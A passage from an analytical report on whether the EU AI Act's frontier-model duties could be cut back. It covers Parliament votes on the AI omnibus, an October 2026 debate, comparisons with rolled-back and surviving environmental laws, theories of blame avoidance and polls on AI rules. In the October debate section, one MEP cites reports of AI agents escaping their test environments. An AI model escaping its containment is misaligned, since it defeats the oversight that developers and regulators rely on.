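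An amendment would also have needed the approval of the governments in the Council to become law. The Council had promised to accept the deal only if the Parliament left it unchanged, so an amended text would have reopened the talks 47 days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. If the Council had then insisted on its own version, the right would have needed 361 votes at second reading, 19 more than it had in the chamber. The count of 342 to 312 therefore measures only the Parliament's ability to demand a deeper cut.

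The March votes are a better comparison because members could vote on amendments separately without breaking a deal. The People's Party could have allied with the groups to its right but repeatedly chose not to. On Amendment 11, a committee proposal, it voted with the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and most of The Left, and won by 471 to 161. Most of the votes against came from the Patriots and from the Conservatives and Reformists. Sovereign Nations voted 25 to 2 with the People's Party, so the right was split here too.

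In *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) Group complains of a gap between what the People's Party and Renew promised in public and how they voted. Müller added that positions can shift, as parts of both groups had on migration, and that his group would now press on economic policy.

### Why the People's Party stayed with the centre

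The People's Party usually votes with the centre, as EUmatrix's counts show. But seven months earlier it had formed a majority with parties to its right on the sustainability omnibus, so it could plausibly have done the same on the AI Act amendment, which also cut back regulation. There are at least four possible reasons why it didn't.

Without a new law by 2 August, the high-risk rules would have started as written. Agence Europe reported that both the Parliament and the Council made it a priority to finish before then. The deadline put most pressure on those who wanted cuts, since failure would have left them with the stricter rules. The Greens and The Left could accept failure because they had seen no need to reopen the Act. This difference in pressure explains the June vote well. Müller had already said in March that his group supported the bill because Europe could not risk further delay,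 according to the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*.

The deadline explains the March vote less well, because four months remained and a right-wing position need not slow the talks that follow. The Parliament adopted its right-wing position on the sustainability omnibus on 13 November 2025 and approved the final law 33 days later. The centrist position on AI took 42 days to become a deal, from 26 March to 7 May, although the Council of the EU (2026) noted that negotiators had settled most of the text by 17 April.

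**The offer from the centre.** The People's Party may have stayed with the centre on AI because the centre offered it enough. On the sustainability omnibus, it turned right only after the centrist compromise had collapsed, whereas the AI compromise held from the committee stage onwards. The centre gave the People's Party a postponement, relief for smaller firms and, in the March text, much lighter rules for products. The Socialists and Greens got fixed dates and the nudification ban. McNamara was pleased to have found a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties". This explanation fits the March and June votes equally well, and it fits EUmatrix's finding that the People's Party usually turns right after talks with the centre fail. It can account for almost any centrist vote after the event, but it does predict that the right becomes the likelier partner if the Socialists refuse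 to discuss a cut that the People's Party badly wants.

The two rapporteurs, Kokalari and McNamara, came from different groups and had to write a joint draft. It contained only the points they agreed on, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and the other groups' negotiators then proposed additions. Jörgen Warborn, by contrast, led alone on the sustainability omnibus. A joint draft favours a centrist starting point, but the full Parliament can overturn a centrist text, as it did with the one from Warborn's committee. Kokalari was also willing to deregulate, and told members that they were "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Having two rapporteurs from different groups probably made the centrist route easier without ruling out the other.

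The amendments that members tabled in February are evidence against the idea that AI divides the Parliament less than climate policy or migration. Bertuzzi's *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* (2026) describes a clear split between left and right, in which centrist and conservative members wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI while progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement. Table.Media's *What the EU Parliament wants to renegotiate in the AI Act* (2026) lists disputes over the scope of the high-risk category, industrial AI, the start dates and who should supervise the rules. These disputes gave the right plenty of issues on which to form a majority. The subject did matter in one respect, because the nudification ban made it awkward to vote the whole package down.

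The offer from the centre explains the votes best, and the deadline made the deal very hard to abandon by June. We can't fully separate the two effects from one law. The distinction matters because future talks would not have that deadline. The frontier duties already apply and would stay in force while parties negotiated cuts to them. The People's Party would not have to accept a modest cut quickly to keep a stricter rule from taking effect, and it would have more time to bargain with the Socialists and to seek a deal with the right.

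### What follows for the frontier duties

Nobody voted on the frontier duties in March or June, since the omnibus left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The 423 votes in favour don't measure support for keeping those duties, because members backed the omnibus for different reasons. Kokalari wanted to relieve companies, while McNamara described it as "preserving the AI Act's architecture". The 135 members on the right who abstained wanted more simplification of the AI Act. Since most of the Act concerns other things, their abstentions don't show that they wanted to cut the frontier duties.

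The unvoted amendment on research, testing and development came closest to affecting frontier AI safety rules, because it covered AI models as well as AI systems. The Act already exempts most such work before a product reaches the market, so the effect would have depended on the wording. A broad exemption could make it harder for the AI Office to ask what a developer had or hadn't tested while training a systemic-risk model. That would weaken Article 55 without changing its text, so a reader who searches future bills only for changes to Article 55 would miss an amendment like this one.

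In the March committee vote, the Conservatives and Reformists also proposed that the Commission keep records of its exchanges with major AI providers, but the committees rejected this. Müller called the proposal a "basic transparency safeguard", needed because the Commission was gaining significant powers under the Act. His group thus wants lighter duties but distrusts both the Commission, which enforces them, and the large companies it deals with. If the Commission tried to loosen the Code of Practice quietly, the group might object to the lack of openness even if it supported the change.

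### The October debate and the Liability Directive

Members discussed frontier AI much more directly in a debate on global AI governance on 22 October 2026. They did not vote on the duties, so the evidence is what individual members said. The table draws on *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) and, for groups it does not quote, on the June positions.

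| Group | Stated position | Direction for frontier duties |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | Kokalari: Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Axel Voss: compulsory testing before release, incident notification, liability and international inspections | Split |
| Socialists and Democrats | No self-regulation by large companies; bring back the liability rules | Stronger |
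| Greens/European Free Alliance | A binding treaty modelled on arms control; liability for AI companies | Stronger |
| Renew Europe | McNamara: talk to China and the United States about global rules | Unclear |
| The Left | No need to have reopened the AI Act (June) | Keep |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Exempt research, testing and development before release (June) | Possibly weaker |
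| Patriots and Sovereign Nations | The omnibus simplified too little (June) | Unknown |

Support for international agreements was broad and easy to give, because calling for a treaty puts no burden on European developers until other countries sign. Speakers disagreed about the EU's own rules. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, cited reports of AI agents escaping their test environments as a reason for stronger safeguards. Kokalari argued that Europe's AI companies were already losing ground to American and Chinese rivals, and said the two groups on the left asking for more rules were on a "different planet".

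Voss, a German conservative, is the most interesting case because he belongs to Kokalari's group. He proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The testing and incident notification he proposed are close to what Article 55 already requires, so he was in effect asking for similar rules worldwide, with compulsory tests before release. One member's speech is weak evidence of how his 183 colleagues would vote. But in June, 15 People's Party members could have stopped a united right by switching sides, so members like Voss could decide the outcome if there are enough of them, which the next roll call on AI will show.

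The sharpest dispute concerned the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 to help people claim compensation for harm involving AI. Victims often struggle to prove who was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, particularly when a system makes decisions on its own. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the October debate, Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a further reason, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but governments in the Council were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight.

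Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI, and argued that AI companies should answer for harm just as the maker of an exploding phone charger does. Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not yet apply. Síkela also pointed to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers some of the same ground.

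The two sides are partly talking about different things. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, argues that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. That is a fair description of the Act, and more fines would not fix the problem. But this doesn't settle whether the 2022 proposal was a good way to compensate people, and Síkela's point about the Council applies to any successor.

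The withdrawal did not weaken any existing duty, because the directive was never law. It is still useful evidence about the centrist majority, which voted together in June to postpone rules but split in October over adding new ones. A formal request to the Commission for a new proposal requires 361 votes, and the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left have 311 seats. They would need 50 more votes even if every Renew member agreed, and nothing in the debate suggests that all of them would.

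## Comparing environmental laws that were cut back with those that survived

The EU has reopened the AI Act once and left the frontier duties alone, so there is no record of how they hold up when a majority tries to cut them. Environmental law has a long record of such attempts. EU politicians, federal politicians in Australia and Canada, and members of the US Congress have tried to cut it back, as have campaigners using ballot measures in two US states. Many of these attempts failed.

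### Choosing cases by the attempt

A researcher should first collect attempts to weaken environmental laws and only then look up how each one ended, because repealed laws alone can't show what made repeal more likely. Suppose eight of ten repealed laws raised household bills. If eight of every ten laws that survived a repeal attempt also raised bills, higher bills don't explain why some laws were repealed and others survived.

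An attempt to weaken a law counts here if someone with the power to start the process did so, through a government bill, a formal review or a petition that reached the ballot. A speech doesn't count. This rule excludes laws so popular that nobody attacked them and quiet weakening through guidelines or weak enforcement, so the results apply only to open attempts.

Five conditions are worth recording for every case: whether control of the government had changed since the law passed, how many separate bodies had to agree to any cut, whether voters could see what the law cost them, whether organised groups with money or members defended it, and how long it had been in force.

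### EU environmental law from 1992 to 2016

Gravey and Jordan used much the same logic to study why politicians kept calling for cuts to EU environmental law for nearly 25 years but very few cuts followed. The question goes back to the American political scientist David Vogel, who argued in 2003 that US environmental policy had reached gridlock because opponents could block new laws and defenders could block the repeal of old ones. He predicted that the EU would end up in the same position.

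Gravey and Jordan coded documents from EU institutions, governments, think tanks and campaign groups to trace who wanted to cut what, and with which arguments. They also interviewed 17 people in EU institutions, business lobbies and environmental groups. They tested three explanations for the lack of cuts: politicians failed to build a winning coalition on what to cut, they agreed on a cut but then met opposition from voters and interest groups, or they never intended to make cuts.

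In the 1990s, most attempts to cut back EU environmental laws were symbolic. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992, the British government, which then held the Council presidency, argued that trimming EU law would save European integration. It listed 37 existing laws to cut, and wanted to repeal one on shellfish waters and weaken five other environmental laws, including those on drinking water and wildlife habitats. Only the Commission could propose the cuts, and its president, Jacques Delors, replied by listing 20 proposals for new laws that the Commission could drop. Germany then persuaded the EU to set up an independent group to review all EU law, but the group's work stalled without support from France and the Parliament.

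Attempts to cut back EU laws became more serious in the 2000s, and the lack of a coalition became the main obstacle. Romano Prodi's Commission promised to cut the number of existing policies by a quarter by 2005, failed, and blamed the Council and the Parliament. In 2004 a group of governments due to hold the presidency in turn agreed on a single list of 17 targets, five of which were environmental laws, all on waste. The word "simplification" helped them agree because it made the idea acceptable to more states. But the commissioner in charge of cutting burdens had no authority over the departments that wrote the laws, and in 2005 the environment commissioner won over his colleagues and saved a set of new environmental strategies.

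After 2010 the Commission's own leaders took up the cause. José Manuel Barroso moved the work into the central secretariat, which answered to him. His successor, Jean-Claude Juncker, put only 23 proposals in the 2015 work programme, compared with an earlier average of about 150 a year. The Commission also withdrew proposals, including one to protect soils. The coalition among governments was still too small. When David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked for a rule that each new EU law should replace an old one, only seven other states backed him.

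Public opposition decided only one case in the period. The Birds Directive of 1979 and the Habitats Directive of 1992 protect wild species and the EU's network of nature reserves, Natura 2000. In 2014 Juncker told his environment commissioner to give priority to overhauling environmental law, starting with a review of these two directives. The Commission's public consultation drew a record 552,471 responses, according to EU Reporter's *Record public response to consultation on Birds & Habitats Directives*. More than 520,000 came through Nature Alert, a campaign by environmental groups. In December 2016 the Commission declared the directives "fit for purpose" and left them unchanged.

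Other events probably helped the campaign. Cameron, whose government had complained about the directives' costs, cited them during the 2016 referendum as a reason to stay in the EU. By the time the Commission decided, Britain had voted to leave, so the government that had pushed hardest for cuts no longer needed concessions. The Parliament had also passed a resolution against reopening the directives. We can't tell from a single case whether half a million responses would have been enough without these events.

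For most of the period, governments asked for cuts while the Commission and the Parliament resisted. Gravey and Jordan warned that if the Commission changed sides, only the greener governments and the Parliament would be left to oppose cuts, "a much-diminished coalition". The Commission could also stop new laws without a vote, by withdrawing proposals or never making them.

### What the EU has cut since 2023

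Gravey and Jordan published their study in 2019, just before the European Green Deal, a programme of new climate and environmental laws that the Commission launched that December. Cuts to those laws began in earnest after the 2024 European election and included the first sustainability omnibus.

The deforestation law went through two rounds of proposed changes. It bans the sale of goods such as cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soya and wood if they come from land cleared after 2020. The Parliament adopted it in April 2023, and large companies were to comply from 30 December 2024. Two weeks before that date, the Parliament gave them another year by 546 votes to 97, with 7 abstentions, according to its announcement. In an earlier vote, a right-wing majority had added a category of "no risk" countries whose goods would have faced far fewer checks, but the Council rejected it.

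A year later the Commission proposed further relief, and this time the Parliament divided. The vote on 26 November 2025 was 402 to 250, according to the European Parliament's *EU deforestation law*. AFP's *EU parliament delays deforestation law, with far-right backing* (2025) reports that the People's Party and the far right carried the vote with part of the liberal centre. The final vote on 17 December was 405 to 242, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament ratifies postponement by one year of application of regulation* (2025). The second delay had 141 fewer supporters and 145 more opponents than the first, but still passed easily.

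The second amendment postponed the law to 30 December 2026, or 30 June 2027 for small firms. It also reduced the paperwork. Only the company that first puts a product on the EU market now has to file a statement about its origin, and small producers file one simplified declaration. The law no longer covers printed products, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation law*. The Parliament justified the delay by the need to strengthen the IT system that handles the statements. That is a reason for more time, but it doesn't explain why books and newspapers should be exempt. The new date still stood in late October, when Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that the law was about to take effect.

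Proposals to weaken the EU's 2035 car rule have not yet become law. A 2023 law requires new cars sold from 2035 to emit no carbon dioxide, a 100 per cent cut from 2021 levels. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lowering the target to 90 per cent. On 4 November 2026 the Parliament's environment committee backed 87.5 per cent, by 48 votes to 30 with 2 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026). Carmakers could make up another 7.5 points by buying credits for low-carbon steel made in the EU.

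If a manufacturer's cars emitted an average of 100 grams per kilometre in 2021, the 2023 law would allow it none in 2035. The committee's text would allow 12.5 grams and let the manufacturer offset up to 7.5 grams with steel credits. The full Parliament was expected to vote in December, and talks with the Council must follow, so the 100 per cent reduction remains law.

Centrist parties negotiated the committee's text. Padeanu, who considered the original target "rather unrealistic", reported in *EU Moves Closer To Keeping Gas Cars Alive After 2035* that negotiators from the People's Party, the Socialists and Renew had agreed on 87.5 per cent. Euronews' *MEPs back further weakening of 2035 car emissions targets* (2026) attributes the change to heavy pressure from carmakers and national governments. Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *The unravelling of the European Green Deal* (2026) traces that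 pressure to 2024, when Italy and Germany joined manufacturers in asking for a review while Chinese electric cars were taking market share. It expects a softer rule to slow the investment that European carmakers need to catch up. Padeanu and the Groupe differ on what is good for the industry, but the vote count is the same whichever is right.

Several smaller changes went the same way:

- The EU put off carbon pricing for heating and road transport from 2027 to 2028.
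- The 2040 climate target is a 90 per cent cut in emissions, but governments may meet five points of it with carbon credits bought abroad.
- After farmers' protests in 2024, the EU loosened the environmental conditions for farm subsidies. The EU's Ombudswoman later found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared that change and the sustainability omnibus, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *EU watchdog slams Commission's undemocratic environmental rollbacks*. She has no power to annul a law.
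- In 2025 the EU moved the wolf from the Habitats Directive's list of strictly protected species to a lower level of protection, as Ludwig Krämer records in Avosetta's *Evolution in EU environmental law*, a list compiled for a network of environmental lawyers.

The wolf is the most informative of these cases, because it is covered by one of the two directives that the public had saved in 2016. The EU first persuaded the parties to the Bern Convention, an international treaty on wildlife, to lower the wolf's protection status, and then amended its own law to match. By taking one species at a time, the Commission avoided a fight over the whole directive.

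### Whether the warning came true

The Commission proposed nearly all of the cuts since 2023, and it used omnibus proposals to put forward many at once. *Under siege in 2025, the European Green Deal is still standing* (2026), by the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, counts ten omnibus proposals by early 2026. Gravey and Jordan had expected the Parliament to remain an obstacle, but the 2024 election removed that obstacle too. *Europe is hollowing out its Green Deal* (Jansen and Jäger, 2025) describes how the centre-right either wins with the far right or threatens to do so to get concessions from the centre-left. The car compromise may be an example of the second.

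The other half of the warning, about proposals that never reach a vote, also has some support. The Commission withdrew its proposed pesticide law in 2024. It has also delayed its package of post-2030 climate laws from December 2026 to at least early 2027, according to Semenova (2026), *The EU has postponed the update to its environmental legislation until 2027*, which cites Politico.

But the EU hasn't repealed any of the main Green Deal laws outright, and it has added some. Krämer writes that it "hardly adopted new environmental legislation" between January 2025 and April 2026, yet his list includes a directive to protect soils, a decade after the Commission withdrew an earlier proposal for one. The Nature Restoration Law, which sets targets for repairing damaged habitats, stayed out of the environmental omnibus of December 2025. *Commission guts environmental laws under pressure from the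 right and lobbyists*, by the Flemish Green party Groen, credits pressure from the Greens and civil society for this, though the party has an obvious interest in saying so.

Vogel's prediction that gridlock would block both new laws and cuts has been less accurate than Gravey and Jordan's. It was a fair description of the 2010s, but after 2019 the EU adopted one of the largest sets of environmental laws in its history, and after 2024 it started cutting them back.

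Jansen and Jäger mainly observe that the EU has kept its headline targets but weakened the instruments meant to deliver them. They write as advocates of the Green Deal, though they accept that some corrections were necessary. But the list above supports their observation, since the 2040 target survives but allows credits, and the carbon price is delayed. A frontier AI equivalent would keep Article 55 and weaken the Code of Practice.

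A second pattern is that the EU changed the deforestation law, carbon pricing for heating, the 2035 car rule and much of the sustainability reporting before they started to apply. A distant start date gives opponents several years, and usually an election, to change a rule before companies have adapted to it. The rules on wolf protection and farm conditions already applied when the EU changed them, so a law that already applies has some protection but can still be cut back.

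The nature directives are now being challenged a second time. In December 2025 the Commission announced a "stress test" of them to find ways to reduce administrative burden without lowering protection, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches a public consultation on EU nature directives*. When the consultation closed on 10 August 2026, 600,000 people had signed a petition against weakening the directives, Eunews (2026) reported. By early November the figure was 1.25 million, more than twice the response of a decade ago. The Commission still included a revision of the directives in its 2027 work programme, according to BirdLife Österreich's *EU-Kommission stellt Naturschutz infrage* (2026). The group, which is part of the campaign, says the stress test's preliminary results point to poor implementation as the problem, not the text. ClientEarth's *EU Commission threatens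 to dismantle EU nature laws despite opposition* says member states also oppose the revision. If the directives survive again with the Commission opposing the campaign, there will be stronger evidence than the 2016 case alone provides that public campaigns help protect such laws.

### Three national laws that fell

Australia's carbon price lasted two years. Before the 2010 election, Julia Gillard, the Labor prime minister, promised not to introduce a carbon tax. She then led a minority government that depended on the Greens and independents, and it passed the carbon price in November 2011. From July 2012 a few hundred large emitters paid A$23 per tonne of emissions. Much of the cost reached households through electricity bills, although the government cut taxes and raised benefits to compensate them.

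Tony Abbott's conservative Coalition won the September 2013 election on a promise to repeal the carbon tax. It lacked a majority in the Senate, which rejected the repeal in March 2014 and again on 10 July, then passed it a week later by 39 votes to 32. The senators who switched belonged to the party of Clive Palmer, a mining businessman, and had held out for a guarantee that energy companies would pass the savings on to customers. The same senators refused to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a state-owned green bank, which survived.

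Canada's Liberal Party ended the country's consumer carbon charge six years after introducing it. Justin Trudeau's government had begun applying the charge to fuels in April 2019, in provinces without a carbon price of their own. By 2024 it had reached C$80 a tonne, or nearly 18 cents on a litre of petrol. The government returned most of the money to households, but drivers saw the charge every time they filled up and the rebate only four times a year. The Conservatives campaigned against the charge for years and led the polls by a wide margin.

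Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as Canada's prime minister on 14 March 2025, and on the same day his cabinet set the consumer carbon charge to zero from 1 April. Parliament did not vote, because the law let the government set the rate by regulation. Carney's Liberals then won the April election. He kept the separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, which voters rarely notice.

Congress cut the American tax credits for clean energy even though they did not raise fuel prices for voters. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 subsidised wind and solar power, electric cars and factories, and much of the new investment went to districts that elect Republicans. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits. But Republicans controlled both chambers after Donald Trump returned to office, and they put the cuts into a budget bill, which needs only a simple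 majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes.

The Senate passed the bill by 51 to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, and the House passed it by 218 to 214 on 3 July 2025. Only two House Republicans voted against it. Because the bill also contained the party's tax cuts, a member who wanted to save a battery factory would have had to vote against those cuts. The credits for electric cars ended that September, and wind and solar projects lost theirs unless they started or finished construction by set dates. Nuclear power and carbon capture, which had Republican backers, kept their credits.

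### Two state laws that held

Washington State's Climate Commitment Act of 2021 makes large emitters buy allowances for their emissions at auction. The auctions began in 2023, petrol prices rose, and opponents collected enough signatures to put a repeal, Initiative 2117, on the ballot. It would also have barred the state from adopting a similar scheme. On 5 November 2024 about 62 per cent of voters rejected it, nearly five points more than voted for Kamala Harris in the state. Environmental groups, tribes, unions and large companies including Microsoft opposed the repeal and far outspent its supporters. They could also cite bus services and other projects that the auctions paid for.

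The same state's voters rejected proposals for new carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018, then rejected a proposal to abolish the state's existing carbon price in 2024. Voters who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no, which in 2024 meant keeping the law.

California's 2006 climate law required the state to bring emissions back to 1990 levels by 2020. Proposition 23, a November 2010 ballot measure, would have suspended the law until unemployment fell to 5.5 per cent and stayed there for a year. Unemployment was above 12 per cent, so the suspension could have lasted many years. Two Texas oil refiners, Valero and Tesoro, were the measure's largest funders. The law's defenders raised about three times as much as the campaign for the measure, and had the support of Arnold Schwarzenegger, the Republican governor who had signed the law. About 62 per cent of voters rejected the measure.

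On the same day, Californians approved Proposition 26, which received much less attention. It made future environmental charges harder to adopt by reclassifying many fees on businesses as taxes, which need a two-thirds vote in the legislature.

### Which conditions separate the two groups

The table combines the national and EU cases. "In force" means the time from when the rule began to apply until the decision on it.

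| Case | Result | New government since adoption? | Whose consent the cut needed | Cost that voters could see | Organised defenders | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, carbon price, 2014 | Repealed | Yes | Both chambers | Yes | Some | 2 years |
| Canada, consumer charge, 2025 | Ended | New leader, same party | Cabinet | Yes | Few by the end | 6 years |
| US, clean energy credits, 2025 | Cut back | Yes | Both chambers and president | No | Strong | Nearly 3 years |
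| EU, deforestation law, 2024–25 | Delayed twice, narrowed | New Parliament | Commission, Parliament, Council | Little | Strong | Not yet |
| EU, wolf protection, 2025 | Lowered | New Parliament | Commission, Parliament, Council | Little | Strong | About 30 years |
| EU, 2035 car rule, 2025–26 | Undecided | New Parliament | Commission, Parliament, Council | Yes, in the choice of cars | Divided | Not yet |
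| EU, nature directives, 2014–16 | Kept | New Commission | Commission, Parliament, Council | Little | Very strong | Decades |
| Washington State, 2024 | Kept | No | Voters | Yes | Strong | Nearly 2 years |
| California, 2010 | Kept | No | Voters | Feared, not yet felt | Strong | Main rules not yet |

The laws that survived had not always been in force longer than those that were cut back. Canada's charge ended after six years, while Washington's law survived when it was less than two years old. The visibility of a law's costs doesn't separate the two groups either. Washington kept its law although drivers paid more for petrol, while American voters lost subsidies that cost them nothing directly. Visible costs do help to explain why Abbott and the Canadian Conservatives chose their targets.

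Every law that survived had organised defenders, but so did two that were cut back, the American credits and the deforestation law. Defenders therefore look necessary but not sufficient. The outcome depended on whether the people making the cut needed the defenders' support. Palmer's senators saved the green bank because Abbott couldn't pass the repeal without them. The 21 House Republicans could also have saved the credits, but nearly all of them voted with their party.

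The number of bodies that had to agree is also a poor guide to whether a law survived. A public vote alone could have repealed the two state laws, yet they survived. Cutting the American credits required three bodies to agree, but one party controlled all three, and the credits were cut back. This fits Tsebelis's point that how far apart veto players' preferences are matters more than how many veto players there are.

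Political control best distinguishes the laws that were cut back from those that survived. Wherever a law was cut, the bodies whose consent was needed had come under the control of people who wanted the cut or would accept it, usually after an election. The nature directives survived a hostile new Commission because the Parliament still opposed reopening them. This finding is nearly circular, so it is useful only if an analyst establishes each body's position before the vote, from earlier roll calls and from what governments have already supported. The Canadian case shows that even the party that wrote a rule may drop it when a rival is winning votes by attacking it.

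Outside the EU, voters in Democratic-leaning states kept both laws that survived, while politicians made the decision in all three national cases where laws were cut back. With so few cases, nobody can tell whether the ballot, the states' politics or the money spent defending the laws explains why they survived.

### How far the comparison reaches to frontier AI

Voters pay energy costs themselves, but frontier AI duties such as those in Article 55 fall on a handful of companies, so a campaign like Abbott's would have few visible costs to attack. The closest match in the table is Canada's industrial carbon price, which survived when the government removed the consumer charge. But Australia's carbon price also applied only to companies, and voters still felt it through their electricity bills. Developers could make voters feel the effects of AI laws by withholding products. Apple and Meta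 have both delayed AI features in the EU and blamed its rules, and European voters would notice if they could not use a popular model.

A low public profile also leaves frontier duties without the kind of following that environmental laws have. More than half a million people answered a consultation about birds and habitats, which was possible because environmental groups had spent decades building their membership. When nine organisations asked the Parliament to reject the AI omnibus in June 2026, it passed with only 57 votes against. Frontier duties also raise no money, so no public service depends on them in the way that some bus services in Washington State depend on carbon auctions.

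Climate damage builds up over decades, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a one-year delay in carbon pricing, so politicians who vote for such a delay rarely have to answer for its effects. Harm from AI can appear within days of a release and be traced to a particular company. After the Grok scandal, legislators took only about half a year to ban nudification tools, and they did so in a bill meant to cut regulation. Environmental law also covers sudden accidents, such as oil spills, but the Green Deal's cuts concerned slow harms. The environmental record may therefore overstate how easily a majority could weaken frontier duties soon after a serious incident, and it offers little evidence about the years without one.

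An AI safety law can also weaken without being amended. Keeping the text of the Birds Directive unchanged was enough to preserve it, because a list of protected species stays useful for decades. A fixed computing threshold can go out of date within a few years, so an analyst who applies the same method to AI laws has to check which models a rule still covers as well as whether its wording has changed.

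The EU cases apply best to frontier AI laws, since the same Commission, the same Parliament and largely the same governments would decide on any cut to Article 55. They also suggest that frontier rules are most exposed before they take effect, because the EU has found such rules easiest to change. The EU's model duties have applied since August 2025, but the laws in New York and Illinois have yet to start, and the Illinois audit requirement doesn't apply until 2028. Of the three states, the ballot cases matter only for California, where citizens can put the repeal of a state law to a public vote. New York and Illinois don't allow this for ordinary laws, so any attempt there would have to go through politicians.

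## Judging what voters and interest groups would reward

In June 2026 the European People's Party and the groups to its right had enough members in the European Parliament to cut the AI Act further, but they did not. A majority uses its votes only if its members expect to gain something, such as popularity, campaign money or an end to an industry's complaints. They also have to weigh the blame they would face if something went wrong. Political scientists have several theories about when the gains are larger, and these lead to different conclusions about frontier duties.

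### Blame, defenders and who pays

R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Suppose a government takes €10 a month from a million people and gives it to another million. The losers are more likely than the winners to notice, remember who did it and vote accordingly, so the government ends up less popular. A politician who expects this will avoid imposing losses, hide them, leave the decision to another body or get rival parties to share responsibility.

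Voters can't blame anyone for a loss they don't notice, and few would notice if the EU's Code of Practice required fewer tests. After a serious accident they might well notice, and journalists would look for whoever had approved the change. Weaver's theory therefore predicts that cuts to frontier AI safety duties will come in years without serious accidents, by routes that attract little attention.

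Paul Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) asked why Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes much less than they had promised. A benefit goes to a specific group while its cost is spread across all taxpayers, so removing it angers the recipients and saves each taxpayer too little to notice. Programmes also create their own defenders. American pensioners became a powerful lobby partly because Social Security gave them an income to protect. Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a law, once in force, creates its own supporters or opponents.

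Frontier AI safety duties don't pay benefits to voters. Repealing one would immediately save a few developers money and leave everyone else with a slightly higher chance of a disaster. By Pierson's reasoning, that makes such a duty easier to cut than a welfare benefit. A duty that supports a profession could be an exception. For example, firms that earn fees from audits under the Illinois law will have a reason to defend it.

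James Q. Wilson's *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) sorts policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Many people benefit | A few benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions | Client politics, such as farm subsidies |
| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics, such as car safety standards | Interest-group politics, such as labour law |

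Wilson's scheme groups frontier AI duties with car safety standards. The many people who benefit have little reason to organise, and the few firms that bear the cost have a strong reason to resist. Such a law therefore usually needs a champion, as car safety had in Ralph Nader in the 1960s, and often a scandal. Public attention later fades while the regulated firms remain. A proposal to cut the duties would then be client politics, because a few firms would gain a lot and everyone else would lose a little. The scheme predicts that the firms will usually win unless another organised group wants to keep the rule.

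Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines why some American reforms lasted after their champions had left. After Congress let airlines set their own fares and routes in 1978, new carriers and route networks developed and the agency that had run the old system closed, so reversing the change would have been very hard. The 1986 tax reform removed many special deductions but left in place the lobbies that had won them, and Congress soon added new deductions. Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023) examines policies that provoke people into organising against them. Frontier developers have the money to organise quickly, so his work suggests an early backlash against safety laws, then acceptance if the laws last long enough for developers to build their procedures around them.

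In *Durable by Design?* (2020), Andrew Jordan and Brendan Moore studied three EU climate policies, on biofuels, car emissions and emissions trading, to see whether legislators can plan for a law to last. A durable policy keeps its aim while its details adapt, but opponents can use the provisions that let it adapt to weaken it. The AI Act has two such provisions, the adjustable computing threshold and the code of practice. They help the frontier duties last only if the officials who use them want the duties to work.

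### What polls on AI rules measure

Large majorities in Europe and the United States tell pollsters that they want AI regulated. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* gives the wording used in 2026 by Eurobarometer, the EU's official survey. Gallup and a think tank put a similar choice to US adults in 2025. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government had done enough. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked about specific rules, and Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026) reported how urgent voters think the matter is. *The AI Safety Majority* is by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safety rules.

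| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurobarometer, 2026 | EU residents | Regulate AI carefully even if developers face some constraints, or restrict it as little as possible despite some safety risks | 80% to 15% |
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
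| Annenberg Public Policy Center | US adults | Whether government has done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI | 65%, 8% and 26% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | US registered voters | How urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation | 77% extremely or very urgent |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Make companies publish the results of safety tests | 89% in favour |
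| AI Policy Institute | US voters | Mandatory standards for the most advanced models, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |

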